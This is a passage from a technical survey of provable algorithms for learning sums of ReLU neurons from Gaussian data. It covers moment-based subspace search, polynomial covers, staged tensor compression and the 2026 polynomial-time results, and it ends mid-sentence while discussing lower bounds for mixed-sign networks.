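The order-2 moment matrix gives the learner an estimate of M = a_1w_1w_1ᵀ + … + a_kw_kw_kᵀ. For any unit vector u,

uᵀMu = a_1(w_1·u)² + … + a_k(w_k·u)².

When the output weights are positive, no term is negative, so the sum is at least a_i(w_i·u)² for each neuron i. If neuron i has a large output weight and its weight vector w_i has a sizeable component along u, then uᵀMu is large regardless of the other neurons.

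When the output weights have mixed signs, the terms of M can cancel. For example, consider a network with output weight 1 on the hidden weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and output weight −1 on (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first pair contributes the 2×2 identity matrix to M and the second pair contributes its negative, so M is zero. But the network is not zero, since its output at x = (1, 0) is 1 − √2, or about −0.41.

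### Searching a grid in the right subspace

In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues used this observation to build the first polynomial-time PAC learner for a small number of neurons with positive weights and arbitrary directions. No such algorithm was known before, even for k = 3, which Klivans had posed as an open problem in a 2017 talk.

Their algorithm estimates M and takes the span V of the estimate's k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the estimate were exact, V would contain the whole hidden subspace. Estimation error can make V miss part of it, but only a part that hardly affects the network's output.

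To see why, suppose that the estimate of uᵀMu is off by at most η for every unit vector u. M has at most k nonzero eigenvalues, and the error moves each eigenvalue by at most η. So for unit vectors u perpendicular to V, the estimate of uᵀMu is at most η and the true value is at most 2η. Now let r be the part of w_i that is perpendicular to V. Since w_i·r = |r|²,

a_i|r|⁴ ≤ rᵀMr ≤ 2η|r|², and therefore |r|² ≤ 2η/a_i.

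The first inequality drops the terms of all the other neurons, which is allowed only because those terms are not negative.

For η = 0.0001, a neuron with output weight 0.1 lies within 0.045 of V, while one with output weight 0.001 can be 0.45 away. But replacing w_i by its projection onto V changes the network's output by at most a_i|r| ≤ √(2ηa_i) in L2 error, which is 0.0045 for the first neuron and 0.00045 for the second. Over all k neurons, the changes add up to at most √(2ηk), so η = ε²/(2k) guarantees that some network with hidden weight vectors in V is within ε of the true one. The number of examples needed is d times a polynomial in k and 1/ε.

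Nearly parallel neurons are not a problem here. Even if the smaller eigenvalue of such a pair is too small to distinguish from the estimation error, the first eigenvector points between the two neurons, so both are still close to V.

The learner then searches V by brute force. It describes each neuron by the single vector a_iw_i, whose length is the output weight. A grid of about (1 + 2k/ε)^k points puts every vector in the unit ball of V within ε/k of a grid point. Moving all k neurons to their nearest grid points therefore changes the output by at most ε. A candidate network consists of k grid points, so there are about

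((1 + 2k/ε)^k)^k = (k/ε)^(O(k²))

candidates, and the learner keeps the one that best fits a fresh batch of examples. With d = 100 and k = 5, the earlier brute-force search had about 10⁸⁰⁶ choices of hidden weight vectors. The same grid in V gives 41²⁵, or about 10⁴⁰.

The total running time is poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(k²)). The two terms add because the search does not depend on d, since every example has only k coordinates after projection onto V. For fixed ε, the second term is k^(O(k²)), which is at most polynomial in d when k² log k is O(log d). So k can grow only very slowly with d, up to about √(log d), ignoring a small logarithmic factor. For d = 10⁶, √(log d) is 3.7. If the constant in the exponent is 1, k = 10 gives 10¹⁰⁰ candidates.

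The learner is proper, meaning that it outputs a network with k neurons and positive weights. Under independent mean-zero noise with standard deviation σ, its squared error is at most ε² times the sum of σ² and the mean square of f. The learner also tolerates a small amount of adversarial label error, and it works for other non-negative activation functions that are not too steep and have a positive degree-2 Hermite coefficient.

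### Polynomials that vanish on the hidden weight vectors

The grid covers all of V because the order-2 moments contain no information about where in V the neurons lie. *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) used higher-order moments to rule out most of V before searching.

Let p be a polynomial whose terms all have degree m. Its square has degree 2m, so the sum

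a_1p(w_1)² + … + a_kp(w_k)²

is a linear combination of the entries of the order-2m tensor a_1w_1^(⊗2m) + … + a_kw_k^(⊗2m). The learner can therefore compute this sum for any p without knowing the neurons. If the sum is zero and all the output weights are positive, p must be zero at every hidden weight vector. With mixed signs this conclusion would fail.

In the earlier example with w_1 = (0.8, 0.6) and w_2 = (0.8, −0.6), the learner can tell from M only that the neurons lie in a certain plane. At order 4 it can test quadratic polynomials, and 9x_1² − 16x_2² is, up to scaling, the only one that vanishes at both vectors. This polynomial is zero on the two lines x_2 = ±0.75x_1, which meet the unit circle at ±w_1 and ±w_2, so the learner has to search only these four points instead of the whole circle.

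In general, vanishing at k points imposes k linear conditions on p, so the polynomials that vanish on all the hidden weight vectors form a subspace of codimension at most k in the space of degree-m polynomials. If their common zero set has dimension s, then (s+m−1 choose m) is at most k, so s is O(m·k^(1/m)). When k = 100, s is at most 100 for m = 1, 13 for m = 2, 7 for m = 3 and 4 for m = 5.

Diakonikolas and Kane came to this idea while trying, without success, to prove that a related problem, learning mixtures of spherical Gaussians, is hard. Very different parameters can have the same moments up to a high order, which seems to be an obstacle for any method based on moments. For example, a network can have ten hidden weight vectors with equal output weights, spaced 18 degrees apart in a plane. Rotating the vectors by 9 degrees within the plane doesn't change the moment tensors at any even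 order up to 18. But the order-2 moments determine the plane, which is easy to search. A hard case would need moments that look the same after every rotation in many dimensions, and the vanishing polynomials rule this out.

### Covering the near-zero set

The learner has only estimates of the moments, so it can only find polynomials that nearly vanish at the neurons with non-negligible output weights. As before, it discards the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, this time in the space of polynomials. It then has to search the set where all the remaining polynomials are nearly zero. This set can be large even if its dimension is low, since even a curve can wind through a large part of a ball.

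The main theorem of Diakonikolas and Kane states that the near-zero set nevertheless has a small cover, which is a finite list of points such that every point of the set is within ε of one on the list. If the moment estimates are accurate enough, the list has at most

(2mk/ε)^(O(m²·k^(1/m)))

points, and an algorithm finds it in time polynomial in its length.

The proof is recursive. It splits the coordinates into a first block of about 3k^(1/m) coordinates and a second block with the rest, and puts a fine grid on the first block. For each grid point c, it substitutes c into those nearly vanishing polynomials that are linear in the first block. The resulting polynomials have degree m − 1 in the second block and must also nearly vanish. For a typical c, they span all but k^(1−1/m) dimensions of the space of such polynomials. The second block is a smaller case of the same problem, with m −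 1 in place of m and k^(1−1/m) in place of k. The (m − 1)th root of k^(1−1/m) is again k^(1/m), so every round needs a grid in only about 3k^(1/m) coordinates. When the degree reaches 1, the near-zero set lies close to a subspace of k^(1/m) dimensions, and an ordinary grid covers it.

For some grid points, the substitution makes too many of the polynomials nearly vanish, and the recursion breaks down. These bad points all lie close to a subspace of at most 2k^(1/m) dimensions. If they spread out further, they would yield more than k independent polynomials nearly orthogonal to all the nearly vanishing ones, which is more than the dimension of the space allows. To handle the bad points, the algorithm restricts the first block to this subspace, which removes about k^(1/m) coordinates, and starts again.

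The exponent m²·k^(1/m) comes from m rounds, each using a grid in O(k^(1/m)) coordinates with spacing that scales roughly as ε^m. The learner can choose m. For k = 10⁶, ignoring constant factors, the exponent is 10⁶ at m = 1, 4,000 at m = 2 and about 350 at m = 7. When m is close to log k, k^(1/m) is bounded by a constant, so the cover has (k/ε)^(O(log² k)) points.

Each point in the cover is a candidate for a single hidden weight vector. The learner can put one neuron at every candidate and fit non-negative output weights to all of them together by least squares, so it never has to try combinations of k candidates. This least-squares problem is convex and takes time polynomial in the number of candidates. Even at m = 1, where the cover is an ordinary grid in k dimensions, this reduces the exponent from k² to k. However, the predictor is a positive combination of far more than k ReLUs, so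 the learner is not proper.

Estimating a tensor of order 2 log k in d dimensions would take about d^(2 log k) examples. The learner avoids this by first using M to reduce the problem to k dimensions. The algorithm needs

O(d²k²/ε⁶) + (k/ε)^(O(log k))

examples and runs in time poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(log² k)). It allows independent Gaussian noise in the labels, with the same form of error guarantee as the grid method. The number of examples is now quasi-polynomial in k, whereas the grid method needs only polynomially many.

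### Compressing high-order tensors in stages

A learner can also predict without locating any neurons. By the moment identity, the Hermite expansion of the network is

f(x) = Σ_m c_m ⟨M_m, H_m(x)⟩, with M_m = a_1w_1^(⊗m) + … + a_kw_k^(⊗m),

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two tensors entry by entry and sums. A learner that knows M_m for every m up to some degree n can predict with the first terms of this sum and ignore the rest. With d = 100, however, M_8 has 10¹⁶ entries. Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, showed how to estimate such terms without ever writing the tensors out. They generalised a technique that Li and Liu had developed for clustering mixtures of Gaussians.

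The tensors are huge, but M_m is a combination of only k products w_i^(⊗m). Suppose the learner has found a k-dimensional space U_t that nearly contains w_1^(⊗t), …, w_k^(⊗t). The next powers, w_i^(⊗t) ⊗ w_i, then lie close to the tensor product of U_t with the original d-dimensional space, which has only kd dimensions. Restricted to this product space, M_(2t+2) becomes a kd × kd matrix, with half of the tensor's indices labelling rows and the other half columns. The learner estimates this matrix from examples and takes its top k singular vectors, which span U_(t+1). The process starts with U_1 = V.

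For each stage, the learner only has to store a table that turns kd numbers into k numbers. To compress a product v_1 ⊗ v_2 ⊗ … ⊗ v_t, it first reduces v_1 to k numbers. It then multiplies each of these by each of the d coordinates of v_2, reduces the resulting kd numbers to k with the next table, and repeats this through v_t. For d = 100 and k = 16, the tables up to order 8 together contain about 181,000 numbers.

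This procedure works for tensors built up one vector at a time, but Hermite tensors do not have this form. For instance, H_2(x) contains the identity matrix. Diakonikolas and Kane solve this by drawing a second Gaussian vector z, independent of x, and using the real part of (x + iz)^(⊗m), divided by √(m!). At order 2, the real part is xxᵀ − zzᵀ, and its average over z is xxᵀ − I. At every order, the average over z is exactly H_m(x), and each sample is easy to compress.

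If the matrix at each stage is accurate to within δ, the error, measured as the distance from √a_i·w_i^(⊗t) to U_t, grows by at most a constant times √δ per stage. The proof repeats the argument for V with w_i^(⊗t) in place of w_i, and again requires positive weights. For a new input x, the learner compresses H_m(x) and its estimate of M_m to k numbers each, takes their inner product, multiplies by c_m and adds up the results for all m up to n. It skips the odd degrees above 1 because c_m is zero for them.

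The choice of n determines the running time. Since the even coefficients c_m shrink like m^(−5/4), the mean square of everything beyond degree n is about n^(−3/2), so an L2 error of ε requires n to be about ε^(−4/3). (Diakonikolas and Kane give ε^(−2/3), which is what this calculation yields if ε bounds the squared error.) If truncation may use up half of the allowed error, then ε = 0.1 requires degree 8 and ε = 0.01 requires degree 140 or so. The variance of the compressed samples can grow by a constant factor with each degree, which multiplies the number of examples by 2^(O(n)). Both the number of examples and the running time are therefore

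poly(d, k)·2^(poly(1/ε)).

For any fixed accuracy ε, the running time is polynomial in d and k, which no earlier algorithm had achieved. It remains polynomial if ε shrinks no faster than 1/log^c(dk) for a certain constant c > 0. The method extends to labels with independent mean-zero noise.

### The three bounds side by side

The table gives the dominant factor of each bound for k = 16, with every unspecified constant in an exponent set to 1 and logarithms in base 2.

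| Method | Factor | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace and grid (2020) | (k/ε)^(k²) | 10⁵⁶⁴ | 10⁸²⁰ | network with k neurons |
| Small covers (2020) | (k/ε)^(log² k) | 10³⁵ | 10⁵¹ | positive combination of many more than k ReLUs |
| Implicit moments (2024) | 2^(ε^(−4/3)) | 3 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁴⁰ | compressed polynomial of degree about ε^(−4/3) |

These numbers are not estimates of running times. Using natural logarithms would change 10³⁵ to 10¹⁷, and doubling the constant in the exponent would change it to 10⁷⁰. The table also leaves out polynomial factors, including one in d and k that multiplies every entry in the last row.

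How the bounds grow is more informative. Implicit moments have the smallest factor at ε = 0.1, but small covers have a smaller one at ε = 0.01. The comparison shifts towards implicit moments as k, the number of neurons, grows. At ε = 0.1, raising k to 1,000 increases the small-cover factor to about 10³⁹⁷ but leaves the implicit-moment factor at 3 × 10⁶.

The predictors also differ in the known bounds on the time needed to evaluate them on a new input. A network with k neurons takes about dk steps, but the bounds for the other two predictors are more than polynomial in k or 1/ε, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. Their own algorithm, which is fully polynomial, keeps the staged compression but uses it to find the hidden directions.

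## Positive output weights: the polynomial-time algorithms of 2026

Chen and colleagues had called it a major open question whether sums of ReLUs can be learned in polynomial time. In October 2026 Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that they can. Their algorithm learns any network with k neurons and positive output weights, even if the hidden weight vectors are arbitrarily close together or linearly dependent. The number of examples and the running time are both polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. With probability at least 2/3, the L2 error of the algorithm's predictor is at most ε times the root-mean-square size of f.

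The algorithm first finds each hidden direction to within about 8 degrees, then repeats the same procedure to shrink the remaining errors. It needs each direction only up to sign, because it estimates the linear part of f separately. As before, we assume that the output weights sum to 1. The algorithm can ignore neurons with output weights below ε/(4k), because together they contribute less than ε/4 to the output. We call the other neurons heavy.

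### Amplifying a small lead

The tensor methods described earlier contract the order-4 moment tensor twice with a vector u. The new algorithm uses a moment tensor of much higher order, 2p + 2, and contracts it 2p times with the same vector u, called a probe. The result, after division by the known Hermite coefficient, is the matrix

M(u) = a_1 |w_1·u|^(2p) w_1w_1ᵀ + … + a_k |w_k·u|^(2p) w_kw_kᵀ.

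Each output weight is now multiplied by a high power of the neuron's correlation with the probe u. If one neuron is slightly more correlated with u than the others, its term dominates for large p, and the top eigenvector of M(u) is almost parallel to that neuron's hidden weight vector.

For example, let w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart, and let u = (1, 0.47). Then w_1·u = 1 and w_2·u = 0.91, so the value for neuron 1 is 10 per cent larger. The table shows how the angle between the top eigenvector and w_1 depends on p.

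| p | Amplification, 1.1^(2p) | Angle to w_1 if a_1 = a_2 | Angle to w_1 if a_1 = a_2/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 25° | 60° |
| 5 | 2.6 | 11° | 59° |
| 10 | 6.7 | 4° | 58° |
| 25 | 117 | 0.2° | 26° |
| 50 | 13,800 | 0.002° | 0.2° |

When neuron 1 has a much smaller output weight, the eigenvector stays close to w_2 until the amplification exceeds 100, at about p = 24. The required p therefore grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the output weights. A heavy neuron has output weight at least ε/(4k), and there are at most k − 1 other neurons, so p can be a constant times log(k/ε).

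When two neurons are nearly parallel, no probe gives one a clear lead over the other, but the algorithm doesn't need such a lead. Both output weights are positive, so the two terms add, and the top eigenvector is close to both neurons, as it was for the order-2 matrix M. The proof fixes a constant ξ of at most 1/300 and requires neuron i to lead by a factor of 1 + ξ only over neurons whose correlation with w_i is at most 1 − ξ in absolute value.

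The algorithm finds suitable probes by drawing them at random. Suppose that u has independent Gaussian coordinates and that w_i·u is a large value z. For any other neuron j, w_j·u equals (w_i·w_j)z plus an independent Gaussian term with standard deviation at most 1. The first part is smaller than z by at least a fixed proportion, and when z is large enough, the second part is unlikely to make up the difference. For this to hold for all other neurons at once, z² has to be a large multiple of log k. A Gaussian variable is that large with probability equal to some negative power of k, so with high probability, polynomially many random probes include, for each heavy neuron, one that favours it.

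### Why the probes are complex

The algorithm still has to estimate M(u) from examples. For a real unit vector u that is nearly perpendicular to all the hidden weight vectors, M(u) is close to a known multiple of the average of

y · h_(2p)(u·x) · (x_⊥x_⊥ᵀ − I),

where x_⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to u and I is the identity on that perpendicular space. This estimate involves no high-order tensors, but it requires too many examples. A random unit vector in a k-dimensional hidden subspace typically has a correlation of about 1/√k with a hidden weight vector, and raising this to the power 2p gives k^(−p). For k = 100 and p = 25, the signal is of order 10⁻⁵⁰. Detecting it would take around 10¹⁰⁰ examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound of d²·k^(O(log(k/ε))) examples for this version, which is quasi-polynomial.

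A longer probe doesn't help, because it magnifies the estimation error along with the signal. The polynomial-time version instead uses complex probes, whose real and imaginary parts are independent Gaussian vectors. It contracts half of the 2p indices with u and the other half with the complex conjugate of u. The formula for M(u) stays the same, except that |w_i·u| is now the absolute value of a complex number.

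The advantage shows up already when u is contracted twice with the matrix I/√d, which has size 1 when we add up the squares of its entries. The contraction gives

(u_1² + … + u_d²)/√d.

For a real Gaussian probe, all the squares are positive, so their sum is about d and the mean square of the whole expression is d + 2. For a complex probe, each u_j² has a random phase, so the terms largely cancel and the mean square is 8, regardless of d. In general, when a complex probe is contracted p times with a tensor of size 1, the mean square of the result is at most 2^p·p!. For a real probe, the mean square can grow like d^(p/2).

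The probes that favour neuron i also satisfy |w_i·u|² ≥ p, so |w_i·u|^(2p) is at least p!. Dividing M(u) by p! leaves neuron i with at least its original output weight, and the bound on the probe's mean square becomes 2^p. Since p is a constant times log(k/ε), both 2^p and the accuracy required of the moment estimates are polynomial in k/ε. The algorithm avoids writing out any tensor of order 2p + 2 by compressing both the moments and the powers of u in stages, as in the previous section.

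For each probe, the algorithm adds the top eigenvector of the estimated M(u) to a list. With high probability, every heavy neuron i has a vector r in this list with |r·w_i| ≥ 0.99, so r is within about 8.1 degrees of w_i or −w_i. The list has polynomial length, but most of its vectors may be useless, and the algorithm has not yet identified the good ones.

A larger p could in principle give much more accurate directions, but that accuracy would require a lead over neurons at much smaller angles, so ξ would have to shrink with the target accuracy and p would grow faster than log(k/ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their method would then take at least quasi-polynomial time, so they use it only for coarse estimates and refine them differently.

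### Turning the error into a new learning problem

Suppose a vector v from the list lies a few degrees from w_i. To correct v, the learner needs the direction of e_i, the part of w_i perpendicular to v. On inputs with v·x = 0, neuron i outputs ReLU(e_i·x). Restricted to these inputs, the network is again a sum of ReLUs with positive output weights, and its hidden vectors are the e_i. The learner can therefore find their directions by repeating the procedure it has just used.

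A Gaussian input satisfies v·x = 0 with probability zero, so the algorithm selects inputs that nearly satisfy it. It accepts each example with probability

exp(−(1/γ² − 1)(v·x)²/2)

for a small number γ and discards the rest. The accepted inputs still have a Gaussian distribution, but their standard deviation along v is γ instead of 1. Stretching them by 1/γ along v makes the distribution standard again. In the new coordinates, the labels come from a network with hidden vectors

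e_i + γ(v·w_i)v

and the same output weights as before. This is an exact identity, so the new problem satisfies all the assumptions of the old one once we rescale the hidden vectors to length 1.

If v is 5 degrees from w_i, then e_i has length 0.087. With γ = 0.001, the extra term along v has length about 0.001, so the new hidden vector is 0.7 degrees from the direction of e_i. The algorithm accepts one example in 1,000 on average, and after rescaling, the neuron's output weight is 0.087 times its old value. This weight shrinks further as v approaches w_i. The algorithm therefore uses a γ of order (ε/k)² and looks for output weights of the same order, which keeps the running time polynomial.

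The new list contains a unit vector r, perpendicular to v, whose correlation with the direction of e_i is at least 0.9 in absolute value. The algorithm rotates v towards r by 4R/5, where R is an upper bound on the unknown angle between v and w_i. It also rotates v by the same amount in the opposite direction, because the sign of the correlation is unknown, and it keeps the original v.

One of these three vectors is within 3R/5 of w_i, up to sign. If v is already that close, the claim holds. Otherwise its angle to w_i is between 3R/5 and R, and rotating v by 4R/5 directly toward w_i would leave an angle of at most R/5. The direction r may be wrong by up to 26 degrees, which is less than half a radian. This moves the end point by at most half of 4R/5, or 2R/5, so the total error is at most R/5 + 2R/5 = 3R/5. A coarse estimate of the error's direction is therefore enough to shrink the error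 by a constant factor at every scale.

### Testing and pruning the candidates

Each rotation step replaces one candidate with polynomially many, since the algorithm has to try every vector in the new list. If it kept them all, the number of candidates after log(k/ε) rounds would be superpolynomial. The algorithm prevents this with a test that discards candidates far from every neuron and a pruning step that removes near-duplicates.

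The test computes a score for a candidate v by averaging y·h_q(v·x) for a large even degree q and dividing by c_q. By the moment identity, this score equals

a_1 |v·w_1|^q + … + a_k |v·w_k|^q.

For q = 11,600, a neuron with output weight 0.01 that is 1 degree from v contributes 0.0017 to the score. If every neuron is more than 2 degrees from v, the total score is below 0.0009, however the output weights are distributed. A threshold between 0.0009 and 0.0017 separates the two cases.

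A test at angle r requires a degree that grows like 1/r², up to a logarithmic factor. The number of examples remains polynomial even at such high degrees because h_q(v·x) is a polynomial in the single number v·x and has mean square 1. The mean square of y·h_q(v·x) grows at most in proportion to q, and 1/c_q² grows like q^(5/2).

Several surviving candidates may be close to the same neuron. The pruning step goes through the surviving candidates in order and keeps each one only if it is more than 2.02r from all those already kept, where r is the angle used in the test. Two kept candidates can't both be near the same neuron, so at most k remain. If the step discards the best candidate for some neuron, it has already kept another within 2.02r of that candidate, and therefore within 3.02r of the neuron.

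Pruning can therefore multiply the error by about 3.02. Each rotation multiplies the error bound by 0.6, so the algorithm performs three rotations before each pruning, and the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.65 per round. With only one or two rotations, the bound would grow by a factor of 1.81 or 1.09 instead. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, 21 rounds reduce the bound from 78 degrees to below ε/(4k), or 0.00025 radians.

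### Fitting the coefficients

At the end, the algorithm has vectors v_1, …, v_m with m ≤ k, and each heavy neuron is close to one of them. It estimates the linear part g·x and chooses non-negative coefficients α_j that minimise the average of

(y − g·x − ½(α_1|v_1·x| + … + α_m|v_m·x|))².

This is a convex quadratic problem with at most k unknowns. If several neurons are close to the same v_j, the coefficient α_j represents the sum of their output weights, so the running time doesn't depend on the condition number κ.

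Evaluating the resulting predictor on a new input takes about dk steps. The predictor isn't necessarily a network with positive output weights, so the learner is not proper. With independent mean-zero noise of standard deviation σ, the error guarantee is the same as for the grid search of 2020, and the complexity increases by a factor polynomial in σ.

The running time is polynomial, but the exponent in the bound is very large. The proof sets p to log(k/a_min)/log(1 + ξ), where a_min is the smallest output weight the algorithm must find. For k = 10, a_min = ε/(4k) with ε = 0.01, and ξ = 1/300, p is about 3,200 and 2^p is roughly 10⁹⁵⁹. The bound on the number of probes is larger still. The constants in the proof are far from optimised, and a more careful analysis could reduce them greatly. As it stands, the theorem describes how the running time grows but does not provide a practical method.

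### Zheng's algorithm: a new probe for every index

Zheng also finds coarse directions, refines them by the same kind of rejection sampling, prunes them to at most k and fits coefficients by convex optimisation. The main difference is that Zheng's main algorithm finds the coarse directions by contracting each index of the moment tensor with a different random vector, although an appendix gives a version with complex Gaussian probes.

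The algorithm compresses the tensors into tensor trains. A tensor train represents an array with t indices as a chain of t small tables, one for each index, with neighbouring tables linked through at most k numbers. The staged compression of the previous section already has this structure. Zheng keeps the compressed coordinates exactly perpendicular at every stage, even when the moment estimates are inaccurate. Let L_t be the average squared distance from w_i^(⊗t) to the retained space, weighted by the output weights a_i. Each stage increases L_t by at most √(2k) times the estimation error of that stage, so the squared errors add up. This is useful when no positive network fits the labels exactly, because part of the error then remains however many examples the learner has.

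A random procedure called the decoder extracts directions from the compressed moments. It draws a vector z_1 with density proportional to

(a_1(w_1·z)² + … + a_k(w_k·z)²)·φ(z),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Contracting the tensor with z_1 on both sides multiplies the weight of neuron i by (w_i·z_1)². The decoder then draws z_2 using the updated weights, and so on, until only a d × d matrix is left. If this matrix is close to a single vvᵀ, the decoder returns v. Otherwise it returns nothing.

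With exact moments, the vectors z_1, z_2, … have the same joint distribution as if one neuron i were picked with probability a_i and every z were then drawn independently with density (w_i·z)²φ(z). Each draw gives evidence about which neuron was picked. For two neurons 60 degrees apart, the overlap between their densities, measured by the integral of the square root of their product, is 0.72. Overlaps multiply over independent draws, so after 20 draws the overlap is 0.0013, and the remaining weight is almost certainly concentrated on the correct neuron. The required number of draws grows like the logarithm of k divided by the smallest output weight of interest.

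A fixed probe is unlikely to favour any given neuron. Zheng's decoder adapts its later draws to the earlier ones. If the moments are accurate enough, it returns a vector close to w_i with probability at least a_i/3, so a neuron with output weight 0.01 appears on average at least once in 300 runs. The probability of returning a vector far from every neuron is at most one hundredth of the smallest output weight of interest. The algorithm can therefore run the decoder many times, keep the directions that come up often, and prune those to at most k. The runs reuse the estimated moments, so they need no new labelled examples.

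Zheng's refinement also works on a different scale, with γ set equal to the current error bound ρ. A neuron at distance ρ from v has a perpendicular part of length about ρ. After the rejection step, its part along v also has length about ρ, so the neuron is now about 45 degrees from v. If the algorithm finds this new hidden direction to within 0.001, undoing the stretching gives the original direction to within 0.003ρ. Pruning triples this error to 0.009ρ, so each round improves the accuracy about 110-fold. However, every coarse search must be accurate to 0.001 radians instead of 8 degrees, which requires moments of much higher order. Zheng lists reducing the polynomial exponents as future work.

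### Noise that depends on the input

Zheng proves two theorems, and in both ε bounds the squared error. The conditional-mean theorem assumes that the average label at every input x equals f(x). The noise may otherwise depend on x in any way, as long as its overall mean square is at most σ². The algorithm returns a network h with positive output weights whose mean squared difference from f is at most ε. Its complexity is (1 + σ²) times a polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability.

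The network has at most k + min(k, d) neurons. The fit initially uses two neurons for each of the k final directions, one for v_j and one for −v_j, since the signs are unknown. If their coefficients are b_j and b'_j, the pair contributes

½(b_j + b'_j)|v_j·x| + ½(b_j − b'_j)v_j·x.

The algorithm keeps each sum b_j + b'_j fixed and changes the differences so that the total linear function stays the same. This is possible whenever more than d pairs have two nonzero coefficients, because the linear function has only d coordinates. The algorithm changes the differences until one coefficient in a pair becomes zero, and repeats until at most d such pairs remain. For d = 100 and k = 1,000, the network shrinks from 2,000 neurons to at most 1,100 without changing its predictions.

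### Labels that no positive network fits

The agnostic theorem makes no assumption about the labels except a known bound on their mean square. Let g(x) be the average label at input x, V the mean squared deviation of the labels from g(x), and A the smallest mean squared difference between g and any k-neuron network with positive output weights summing to at most 1. No predictor has a squared error below V, and the best network in the class has error V + A. Zheng's algorithm returns a network H with

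average of (y − H(x))² ≤ V + C·k³·log^(9/2)(2k/ε)·A + ε,

where C is a constant. This network also has positive output weights summing to at most 1, and it has O(k log(2/ε)) neurons.

The large factor multiplies only A, so pure noise of any strength adds only the unavoidable V to the error, though it increases the number of examples required. If g belongs to the class, A is zero and the bound is V + ε.

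The factor k³ arises because the mismatch between g and the class prevents the coarse search from finding neurons with small output weights. The mismatch changes the moments by an amount proportional to √A, so the search can find only neurons whose output weight exceeds about √k·log^(9/4)(2k/ε)·√A. Missing up to k neurons near this threshold can produce an L2 error of k times this threshold, which is a squared error of about k³·log^(9/2)(2k/ε)·A.

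Refinement is also harder in this setting. The rejection step keeps a fraction ρ of the examples, and in the worst case most of the mismatch lies on those inputs, so its mean square there can be up to 1/ρ times its overall mean square. The learner therefore cannot detect light neurons at small scales and has to accept less accurate directions for them.

To limit the error from using an approximate direction v, Zheng separates a neuron's slope from the location of its kink. The function that equals w_i·x when v·x is positive and zero otherwise has the correct slope but switches on in slightly the wrong place. It differs from the neuron only where w_i·x and v·x have opposite signs, and |w_i·x| is small there. The squared error therefore grows like the cube of the angle between w_i and v. At 0.1 radians the L2 error is 0.015, whereas replacing w_i by v gives 0.070.

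These functions are linear in the slope, so the learner can fit all the slopes by convex optimisation. It then replaces each fitted function with an ordinary ReLU of the same slope. A penalty in the optimisation keeps the error from this replacement small. Different neurons become undetectable at different scales, so the learner keeps the directions found in every round, which is why the number of neurons includes a factor of log(2/ε).

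The guarantee is weak unless some network in the class fits the data very well. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, k³·log^(9/2)(2k/ε) is about 9 million. The largest possible mean square of a network in the class is 1/2. Even if C were 1, the middle term would be smaller than that only if A were below roughly 5 × 10⁻⁸. For a single ReLU, Guo and Vijayaraghavan achieve a constant factor with any bias, while Zheng's theorem requires all biases to be zero.

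### The two papers compared

| | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Zheng, conditional mean | Zheng, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | f(x), optionally with independent mean-zero noise | average f(x), noise may depend on x | any with a known bound on their mean square |
| Meaning of ε | L2 error relative to the size of f | squared error | squared error beyond V and the multiple of A |
| Predictor | linear function plus at most k absolute values | positive network, at most k + min(k, d) neurons | positive network, O(k log(2/ε)) neurons |
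| Dependence on noise | polynomial in σ | linear in 1 + σ² | polynomial in the bound on the labels |

Zheng measures computation in exact operations on real numbers, including square roots and eigenvalue decompositions. Real computers round their results, so bounding the number of bit operations requires a separate analysis of the rounding errors. Diakonikolas and colleagues state their result simply as a polynomial running time. Neither learner is proper, because both may return more than k ReLUs. The grid search from 2020 is proper but much slower.

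Diakonikolas and colleagues posted their paper after Zheng's and note that the two papers have essentially the same main result and share core techniques, some terminology and some constants.

### Why the method does not extend to mixed signs

Both algorithms rely on positive output weights, which prevent the contributions of different neurons from cancelling. If a candidate v lies midway between two neurons with output weights 1 and −1, for example, their contributions to its test score cancel exactly, and the test may reject v even though it is close to both neurons. With such mixed signs, cancellation can also occur in the matrix M(u), so its top eigenvector need not be close to any neuron. In Zheng's decoder, negative weights could make the density of z negative.

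Beyond the problems with these individual steps, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues has a more basic limitation. It uses the labels only through averages of y times a function of x. The moments and the test scores are clearly averages of this form. Rejection sampling preserves the form because it accepts or rejects each example based only on x, so an average over accepted examples is an average over all examples with an extra factor that depends on x. The final regression uses the labels only through the averages of y·x and y·|v_j·x|.

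The algorithm can therefore run as a CSQ algorithm, and for mixed signs every CSQ algorithm has superpolynomial complexity in the worst case. Diakonikolas and Kane's mixed-sign learner, in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, takes (dk/ε)^(O(k)) examples and time, which is close to the best possible for a CSQ algorithm. Better probes or more careful pruning cannot overcome this limit, so a fully polynomial learner for mixed signs would have to use the labels in some other way.

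## Mixed signs: the lower bound for methods that use only correlations with the label

The algorithms for positive output weights all learn from averages of the label times a function of the input. With mixed signs, the neurons' contributions to these averages can cancel up to any chosen order while the network's output stays well away from zero. In 2020 Diakonikolas and colleagues used such networks to prove that no CSQ algorithm learns mixed-sign networks in time polynomial in both d and k. Goel and colleagues independently proved a weaker bound with a different construction. Neither result needs an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, because both allow the algorithm unlimited computation and restrict only how it accesses the data.

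### Eight neurons that cancel

Consider the following function of two Gaussian coordinates:

f(x) = |x_1| + |x_2| − (|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 − x_2|)/√2.

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), this is a network of eight ReLUs. Its hidden weight vectors are 45 degrees apart, and its output weights alternate between 1 and −1. Four of these neurons made up the earlier example in which M was zero. Adding the other four, which have the negated hidden weight vectors, also removes the linear part, which would have revealed a direction in the plane.

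We can check the moments order by order. The output weights sum to zero, so the average of f is zero. The odd moments vanish because f(−x) = f(x). At order 2, the axis vectors and the diagonal vectors cancel, as in the earlier example. At order 4, contracting the tensor sum with u = (1, 0) on every index gives

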